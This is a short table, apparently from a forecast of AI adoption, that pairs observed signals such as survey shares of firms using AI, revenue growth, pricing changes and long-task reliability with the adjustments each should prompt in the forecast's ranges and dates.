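|---|---|
| More than 40% of firms use AI in several surveys in a row | Drop the 40% ceiling and raise the lower end of the 2030 range |
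| Growth falls below five points a year while funding is plentiful | Lower the ceiling |
| Revenue grows quickly but the share of firms levels off | Raise the forecast of revenue, not of use |
| Developers raise prices or limit free use, and few customers leave | Raise the forecast for use after a funding collapse |
| Reliability on long tasks improves as quickly as accuracy | Bring forward the dates for unattended use |
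| AI assists with more than 10% of working hours before 2028 | Give more weight to the fast case |
| AI companies' research speeds up severalfold | Stop extending past trends in capability, and widen every range beyond two years |
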